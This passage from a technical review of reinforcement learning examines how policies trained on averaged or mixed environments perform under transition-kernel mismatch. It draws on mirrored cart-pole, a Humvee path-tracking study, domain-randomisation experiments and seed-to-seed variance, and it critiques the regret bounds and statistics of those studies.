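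On the random MDPs, the regret grows faster than the kernel distance. Raising the noise level from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the distance by four and the regret by 11. This is probably because a small change in the kernel alters the best action only where two actions are almost equally good. Such near-ties are rare, and choosing the wrong action in one adds little regret. Both the number of wrong choices and the regret from each rise with $\kappa$, so the total regret should grow roughly as $\kappa^2$ at first.

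The bounds can't capture this. The averaged kernel shares at least $1-\kappa$ of its probability with $P_0$, so the total variation distance between them is at most $\kappa$. For $\kappa=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, Lobel and Parr's tight formula limits the same-policy gap to 64% of the largest possible value. The regret bound is twice that, which is more than 100% of the largest possible value, while the measured regret is 0.5% of the best score.

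The windy cliff is also a milder test than its noise levels suggest. Its kernel is linear in the wind strength, so averaging windy cliffs gives another windy cliff with an intermediate wind. At $\kappa=0.8$, the total variation distance between the averaged kernel and $P_0$ is at most $0.8/3=0.27$ in any draw and averages at most 0.13 over draws. The best route across a small grid probably stays the same over much of that range.

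Heterogeneity only partly explains why ProjPAvg does much worse on the cliff. ProjPAvg is already 14 points below the best score at $\kappa=0$, where the environments are identical. SoftPAvg optimizes the same objective, and its score falls by only 0.38 points between the top and bottom rows. So most of ProjPAvg's decline must come from how it searches for a policy, including its longer interval between averages (32 local updates, against four for SoftPAvg).

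A second experiment on the cliff scored policies on the mixture itself. QAvg averaged 129.55, and SoftPAvg reached 129.65 at its best communication interval, with a standard error of 0.17 for each. Solving the averaged kernel instead of the mixture did not measurably lower the score here, although it would be a serious mistake at the priced gate.

Jin and colleagues did not report visitation distributions. The grid is small enough that a computer can solve the balance equation for every environment almost instantly, so one could check how closely the visitation TV tracks the loss.

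Jin and colleagues also trained neural networks on simulated robots and pendulums with varying dimensions or masses, using five environments for training and 20 new ones for testing. The shared policy did better than independently trained policies in both the training and test environments, but they say they could not quantify how heterogeneous the environments were. In a variant, each environment had its own short learned vector, and all other parameters were shared. In a new environment, adjusting only the vector worked better than also retraining the network. This variant requires some training in the deployment environment, so its results don't apply to a policy deployed unchanged.

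### Mirrored environments

Wang, Yang and Su (2026), in *Personalized Multi-Agent Average Reward TD-Learning via Joint Linear Approximation*, argue that the environments in earlier work, including Jin and colleagues', are too similar, because a single policy can do well in all of them. They propose adding mirrored environments, which reverse the effect of the agent's actions. In the mirrored cart-pole task, where a cart must keep a pole upright, a command to push left moves the cart right.

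Mirroring defeats the averaged kernel completely. If half the environments are otherwise identical mirror images of the rest, then for every state

$$\bar P(\cdot|s,\text{left})=\tfrac12P(\cdot|s,\text{left})+\tfrac12P(\cdot|s,\text{right})=\bar P(\cdot|s,\text{right})$$

so both actions have the same effect and QAvg has no basis for choosing between them. A memoryless policy for the mixture fares little better, because any rule that steadies the pole in one environment tends to topple it in the other.

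Wang and colleagues conclude that agents can't effectively learn a shared policy in this setting. That is true of memoryless policies, but a policy with memory could push once, see which way the cart moved and reverse its later commands if necessary. Cart-pole is deterministic, so one push is enough to tell the two versions apart. The total variation distance between their transition kernels is 1, the maximum, which makes this one of the easiest mixtures for a policy with memory.

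Wang and colleagues compared three ways of training six agents, three of them in mirrored environments. The agents either shared a whole network, learned separately, or shared the lower layers while each kept its own output layers. The partly shared networks earned higher rewards than both alternatives for most agents, on cart-pole and on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Each agent ends up with its own policy, so these results concern the benefit of sharing data between specialists. Wang and colleagues did not deploy any policy outside the training environments.

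The experiments can't show how the performance loss grows with the mismatch, because the environments are either mirrored or not. On cart-pole, the mirrored versions also have longer poles, stronger gravity and a different starting position, and the starting position gives the agent a clue about which version it is in. On Acrobot only the mirroring differs, so that comparison better isolates its effect. Wang and colleagues used three random seeds and report learning curves but no table of final rewards.

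In a separate test, Wang and colleagues held the policy fixed, varied the length of Acrobot's first link from 1.5 to 3 across agents, and slightly changed one agent's second link. The agents had to learn the value of one starting state under that policy. For most of them, a single shared value function converged to the wrong value, as one would expect when the same policy has different values in different environments. This experiment isolates the effect of the dynamics on a fixed policy's value, but the researchers did not compare the value differences with any distance between the environments' transition kernels or state visitation distributions.

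### One policy for hard ground and soft soil

Mixing environments can also help, even when the policy is later used in only one of them. In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Zhang and Negrut (2026) trained policies to steer a simulated Humvee along a given path. Their detailed simulator, Chrono, is too slow for reinforcement learning, so they trained neural networks to imitate it and trained the policies entirely inside those networks. They trained one network on both hard ground and soft soil, and two specialist networks on one surface each. They then tested the policies in Chrono on 20 new paths per surface, including bumpy hard ground that none of the networks had been trained on.

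In the table, the model error is how far the learned model's path drifts from Chrono's over ten seconds when both receive the same recorded commands, as a share of the distance travelled. The tracking error is the policy's root-mean-square distance from the desired path over each run in Chrono.

| Test surface | Training surface | Model error | Median tracking error (m) | Mean tracking error (m) |
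|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, flat | both | 3.7% | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| Hard, flat | hard only | 3.8% | 0.174 | 0.219 |
| Hard, flat | soft only | 39.6% | 0.232 | 0.259 |
| Soft | both | 5.4% | 0.180 | 0.249 |
| Soft | hard only | 194.1% | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| Soft | soft only | 4.2% | 0.231 | 0.361 |
| Hard, bumpy | both | not reported | 0.149 | 0.229 |
| Hard, bumpy | hard only | not reported | 0.187 | 0.238 |
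| Hard, bumpy | soft only | not reported | 0.213 | 0.418 |

The policy trained on both surfaces beat each specialist on the specialist's own surface. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the specialists are not the best policies for Chrono. Even if training finds the exact optimum, a specialist is optimal only for its learned model, so it can still have regret in Chrono. Training also differed from the test in that it rewarded smooth control as well as accurate tracking, and its episodes began with the vehicle already moving, whereas the test runs began at rest.

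Model error doesn't explain the specialists' disadvantage, because the mixed and specialist models were almost equally accurate on flat hard ground, and the specialist's model had the lower error on soft soil. The specialists more likely did worse because each practised on only the 20 paths for its own surface, while the mixed policy practised on all 40. Zhang and Negrut attribute the differences mainly to the learned dynamics and the range of terrain, but they would have to train each specialist on 40 paths to separate these effects from the number of paths.

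The policy also had little need to compromise between the surfaces, because it could infer which one it was on. The surface was not given as an input, but the last ten states and actions were, including the load on each tyre and the speed of each wheel. The wheels slip by about 25% on soft soil and hardly at all on hard ground. Training on both surfaces might have hurt a memoryless policy without the wheel speeds, which this experiment could not detect.

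The advantage on flat hard ground is small, at 1.7 centimetres in the median. The middle half of the mixed policy's errors ranged from 9.9 to 23.6 centimetres and the specialist's from 16.3 to 27.7, so the two ranges overlap. The advantage on soft soil is larger, especially in the mean. These comparisons use one checkpoint per policy, so they don't show how much another training run would change the ranking.

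### Model error and lost performance

In Zhang and Negrut's experiments, the model with by far the largest error on each surface produced the worst policy, but smaller differences in model error did not predict how the policies ranked. Even some large errors did limited damage. On flat hard ground, the soft-soil model had ten times the error of the hard-ground model, but the policy it produced had a median tracking error only a third higher.

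Feedback probably accounts for much of this. The model error comes from replaying fixed commands, so any drift accumulates, whereas the policy receives its distance from the path 20 times a second and can steer back. This ability to recover keeps the loss small, as in the earlier example of a robot that climbs back onto its walkway after a slip.

Switching from hard ground to soft soil also hurt performance much more than the reverse. A policy trained on soft soil did fairly well on hard ground, but one trained on hard ground overshot the turns on soft soil. The total variation between the two transition kernels is the same in either direction, so it can't explain the difference.

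One-step error can be a poor guide to error over a longer run. When Zhang and Negrut removed the mixed model's surface label, its one-step training loss hardly changed, but its ten-second error on hard ground rose from 3.7% to 8.3%. Without the label, the model has to infer the surface from recent motion, and it apparently blended the two kinds of dynamics. Small errors in a consistent direction can add up over ten seconds.

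Some of the smaller differences in model error may be due to chance. When Zhang and Negrut retrained the mixed model on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data, its error on hard ground was 4.2%, 8.1%, 7.0%, 3.9% and 3.7%, respectively. More data should not nearly double the error, so these figures are probably quite noisy. The soft-soil specialist's advantage of 1.2 percentage points is much smaller than the largest of these changes.

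Two other tasks in the same work give a direct estimate of the same-policy gap. A policy that moves a robot arm to a target succeeded in about 96.9% of episodes in the learned model and in 97 of 100 trials in Chrono. A policy that drives a tracked vehicle to a goal succeeded every time in both, even though the vehicle's learned model drifted by 5.85% of the distance travelled over five seconds. But success is a coarse measure, because the vehicle only had to come within 75 centimetres of a goal 20 to 40 metres away. All three of the arm's failures in Chrono involved targets in a low region that the model's training data had under-sampled, which suggests that a model with a small average error can still have larger errors where its data are sparse.

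None of these figures measures visitation divergence. Zhang and Negrut ran the trained policies in both the learned models and Chrono, so they could have compared the states visited in each. They tested only in simulation and name hardware tests as a next step.

### How widely to randomise

An engineer who can't identify the deployment environment might randomise as widely as possible. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, using 18 simulated control tasks and three algorithms: PPO, SAC (which reuses stored experience) and TD-MPC2 (which learns a model and plans with it). They trained each algorithm at five levels of randomisation, from fixed standard parameters to very wide ranges for mass, damping, actuator strength, friction and the lengths of the robot's parts.

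They tested the policies, without further training, in two fixed sets of 15 environments. The near-nominal set draws every parameter from the same ranges as the narrow training level. The shifted set draws them all from bands on either side of those ranges. Masses, for example, are 70–85% or 115–130% of the standard value.

Wider randomisation did not steadily improve performance. In the near-nominal environments, narrow randomisation often beat training with fixed parameters, but wider randomisation could reduce the gain. In the shifted environments, the broad and extensive levels did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though only those two levels fully cover the shifted set. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, policies trained at the narrow level did well in the shifted environments despite never training in one. Results varied with the task and the algorithm, and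 none of the three algorithms benefited consistently more than the others.

The published ranges suggest one reason. If each of the five parameters is scaled by a single factor, drawn uniformly and independently of the others, we can calculate how often each kind of test environment occurs in training.

| Training level | Range of mass | Training draws with all five parameters near nominal | Training draws with all five in the shifted bands |
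|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | 100% | 0% |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | 15% | 0.2% |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | 0.16% | 0.19% |

The extensive level covers the whole shifted set but devotes no more of its training to that set than the moderate level does. Most of its draws have at least one parameter outside both test ranges. Hamed and colleagues also point to this trade-off between coverage and concentration.

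The earlier bound on regret after a change of weights partly predicts these results. The bound is $C$, the regret that some policy can stay within in every training environment, multiplied by the largest ratio of deployment to training probability. For the shifted set, this ratio is 32 at the broad level and 521 at the extensive level, and $C$ can only grow as the range widens, so the bound is lower at the broad level. At the narrow level the ratio is infinite, so the bound can't explain the success on the finger task. A policy can do well outside its training range if the same behaviour still works there, and comparing probabilities alone can't show whether it does.

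Hamed and colleagues report returns rather than regret. A robot with 30% more mass and 30% weaker actuators has only 54% of the usual force per unit of mass, so even the best policy may earn a low return. Comparisons between training levels avoid this problem because all the policies face the same test environments, so the best achievable return cancels out. But the returns don't show whether a widely randomised policy did badly because even the best compromise was poor or because training had not found it. Hamed and colleagues describe the mismatch only by the parameter ranges and don't measure kernel or visitation distances.

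### Differences between training runs

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce very different policies. For ProjPAvg on the windy cliff with no noise, Jin and colleagues report a standard error of 0.34 over 16,000 runs. Multiplying by the square root of the number of runs gives a standard deviation of about 43 points, more than twice the 16 points that ProjPAvg lost as the noise level rose to 0.8. QAvg had almost no spread in the same environment, so the variation must come from ProjPAvg's training.

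A mean of 119.97 with this spread would fit a method that finds the best policy in about nine runs out of ten and scores roughly zero in the rest. An engineer would probably care more about those failures than about the mean. If one run in ten does fail, an experiment with three seeds would include no failures 73% of the time.

On the random MDPs the standard deviation is about 6 or 7 points, partly because the environments differ between runs. Detecting QAvg's fall of 2.13 points with reasonable confidence would take roughly 70 to 100 independent runs at each noise level. Researchers working with large neural networks can rarely do that many runs, so they can easily miss a moderate effect of the dynamics or mistake chance variation for one.

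Hamed and colleagues trained six runs for each learning curve but used only the best-performing run in the transfer tests. Their box plots therefore show how returns vary across the 15 test environments, not across training runs. If one run in ten fails, the chance that all six fail is one in a million, so the best run would almost never be a failed one. The reported results are relevant to an engineer who also trains six policies and deploys the one that does best in simulation, but they are too optimistic for someone who trains only one. They also don't show whether wider randomisation makes a failed run more likely, or how much the worst-case return varies between runs.
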